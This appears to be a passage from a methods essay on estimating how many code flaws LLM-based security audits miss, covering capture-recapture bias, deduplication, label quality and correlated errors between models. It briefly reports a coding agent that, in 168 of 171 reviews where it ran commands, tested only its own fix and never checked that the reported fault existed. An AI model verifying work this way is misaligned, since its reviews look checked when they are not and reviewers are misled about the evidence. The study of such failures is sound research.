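Specialisation causes the opposite error. Say a program has 30 flaws, 15 in injection and 15 in access control. A looks for injection and B for access control, and each finds 12 flaws of the assigned type and three of the other. If the flaws each finds within a type are random, they will have about five in common, and the estimate will be 15 × 15 / 5 = 45. Together they have again found 25 of the 30 flaws, but the estimate implies that they missed 20 instead of five. If they had no flaws in common, the formula would divide by zero.

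Briand and colleagues recognised this problem. They mentioned a formula by Ebrahimi that allows for specialisation, but didn't test it because their inspectors had not specialised.

A shared blind spot is harder to detect. If the program in the first example had another 30 flaws of a kind that neither auditor would ever notice, A and B would still find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common. The estimate would still be 30, but the true number would be 60.

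Capture-recapture is a poor way to compare a taxonomy-guided swarm with repeated open-ended audits. It tends to overestimate the total number of flaws when agents look for different types, which makes the swarm look incomplete. Copies of one open-ended agent tend to share blind spots, which leads to an underestimate. The open-ended audits could therefore look more complete even if both approaches found the same number of flaws.

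Theodoro (2026) shows in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that such estimates can be wrong with little warning. He used several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. When the simulated logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one other record couldn't show, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true number only 19% of the time. The intervals were barely wider than before, so the result didn't reveal the problem. Theodoro also cites a preprint by Hirashima that applies capture-recapture to security audits by language models and treats each audit "lens" as a catch. If the lenses direct the model to different flaw types, the estimate could be too high for the same reason as with the two specialists.

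False findings also distort the estimate. If five of A's 20 findings are false and B reports none of them, the correct estimate is 15 × 15 / 10 = 22.5, not 30. The uncorrected estimate is too high by a factor of 1/0.75, where 0.75 is A's precision. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a comparison of a text search with a complete index of a large computer-checked proof. The search had a precision of 82%, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number. Ecologists call the equivalent errors "ghosts", nonexistent animals that are recorded when somebody misidentifies a sample and are never caught again.

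### Using rare discoveries to estimate what remains

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies a related idea from ecology to fuzzing. He treats each distinct program behaviour as a species and each test input as a captured animal. If many behaviours have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared yet. The probability that the next input reveals something new is roughly

behaviours seen exactly once / inputs tried so far

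Böhme tested such estimates on six programs, fuzzing them for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew.

The git2 audits illustrate the calculation. Fifteen of the 51 new defects appeared in only one of the 24 audits, so another audit drawn from the same mix of models and prompts should add about 0.6 new defects (15/24) on average. But Böhme's estimates apply only to behaviour that the fuzzer used could find. Similarly, if a swarm with a fixed list has almost stopped finding new flaws, this is evidence that the same search has little left to find, but a search for other types might still find many.

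### Deciding what counts as one flaw

All these measures depend on how researchers merge duplicate findings. Fuzzing researchers often group crashes by the last few functions that ran before each crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) checked this method against known bugs and found that the crashes from one bug were split into about 46 groups on average. About 16% of the groups for one bug also contained crashes from another, so the method could count the same bug many times and also miss bugs that were grouped with others.

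Merging by root cause avoids many of these errors. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) treats two crashing inputs as the same bug if one fix stops both from crashing the program. The fix must remove only one bug, because a broad patch would make unrelated bugs look like duplicates.

The choice can change the overlap a lot. In the first example, A and B shared 10 of 25 flaws, an overlap of 40%. But if six of the flaws that only A found and four that only B found are all calls to the same faulty function, one fix would remove all ten. Counted by root cause, A then has 15 flaws, B has 12, and they share 11 of 16, an overlap of about 69%.

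| | Counted by location | Counted by root cause |
|---|---|---|
| A's flaws | 20 | 15 |
| B's flaws | 15 | 12 |
| In common | 10 | 11 |
| Overlap | 40% | 69% |
| Estimated total | 30 | about 16 |

Audits are also harder to compare when one finding bundles several flaws. A finding that access checks are missing "throughout the application" could match a dozen specific findings from another audit, or none, depending on the matching rule. A category list may also encourage agents to split one flaw into two findings, if one agent reports a line as SQL injection and another reports the same line as missing input validation.

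People or models often have to decide whether two findings describe the same flaw. Briand and colleagues had two people merge the inspectors' lists, because inspectors described the same defect in different words and places. Galea Curmi and Wilde used software to retrieve possible matches and a model to help decide among them.

### Whose labels, and how common the flaws are

Researchers can agree on what counts as one finding but still disagree about whether it is real. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an earlier study in which models judged whether short programs met their written requirements. The main labels came from running the programs against tests. Further checks against the requirements, mostly of programs that the models had rejected, showed that 79 programs labelled correct were defective. One was supposed to return the smallest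 number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returned 6, but 6! (720) is not divisible by 7.

The six models had to explain and fix any problem they reported. They rejected 16.0% of the correct programs under the test-based labels, but only 5.9% under the revised labels. They caught about 99% of the defective programs under both.

How many rejections are false also depends on how common defects are. If b is the share of programs that are defective, r is the share of correct programs that the model rejects, and d is the share of defective programs that it catches, then

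false share of rejections = r(1 − b) / (r(1 − b) + db)

Farrag gives the results for two values of b.

| Defective programs | Test-based labels | Revised labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.2% | 34.7% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 12.1% |

The same model answers can therefore seem mostly wrong or mostly right, depending on the labels. The revised labels are probably better but may slightly favour the models, because Farrag mainly rechecked programs that the models had rejected. Rechecking only one audit's disputed findings would give that audit a similar advantage in a comparison.

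If only 1% of the programs were defective, about 85% of the rejections would be false even with the revised labels. Similarly, an agent assigned a rare flaw type may report mostly false findings even if it judges code as well as an agent assigned a common one. A benchmark in which half of the samples contain the named flaw will make a long list of flaw types look far more precise than it would be on ordinary code.

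### Keeping everything else equal

To isolate the effect of a list, researchers have to give both audits the same model, budget, number of runs and process for checking findings. In Farrag's replication, the models wrongly rejected 20.3% of programs under the original scoring, compared with 60.7% in the earlier study. The models, settings, system prompt and dates had all changed, so Farrag can't say which change caused the difference.

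Comparing audits over the same number of runs can give a different result from comparing them on the same total budget. In the git2 experiment, giving DeepSeek a target more than doubled the number of new defects it found per run, but most of that advantage disappears if the unguided runs get the same total budget.

It is hard to check both audits' findings to the same standard. Galea Curmi and Wilde had every model review its own findings with the same prompt, but a stricter model would still discard more real flaws than a lenient one. Repeated checks can also disagree. When Farrag's models reconsidered 167 programs they had rejected despite a "correct" label, they accepted 28. Being able to run code doesn't guarantee a proper check either. A coding agent in the same study ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version and never tested whether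 the original program had the reported fault.

Researchers who compare fuzzers have faced these problems for years. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* found shortcomings in the evaluations of all 32 papers it examined. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) later found that no fuzzing proposal it examined strictly followed every recommended practice.

### How far different models share errors

Using different models may not avoid shared blind spots, because models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or are both accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent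 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models err together. Applied to two auditors that miss shares p and q of the flaws, it is

missed by both = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each auditor misses 30% and the misses are independent, both miss 9% of the flaws. With a correlation of 0.36, both miss 17%, and with 0.26, both miss 14%.

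Gorbett and colleagues found those average correlations between models from the same family and from different families, using one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. The models were judging whether statements were true, not auditing code. Choosing models from different families reduced the share of false statements that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method the share rose slightly. Accuracy also matters more than correlation in the formula. If both auditors missed 20% of flaws instead of 30%, they would jointly miss only 10% even with the higher correlation.

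The evidence from security audits is less clear. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which promotes specialised security models, reports that every model it tested missed some of the same vulnerable samples and flagged some of the same harmless code. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents evidence against a shared blind spot. Models from four companies found essentially the same five planted defects in a specification of about 114 lines. But all the models followed the same checklist, and their agreement on the defects they found can't show whether they would also miss the same ones.

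In Galea Curmi and Wilde's pool, 38 flaws, or 14% of the total, each came from only one model. Some probably reflect real differences between models. Others may be due to chance, since an average run found only 68% to 91% of the flaws that the same model found in two runs.
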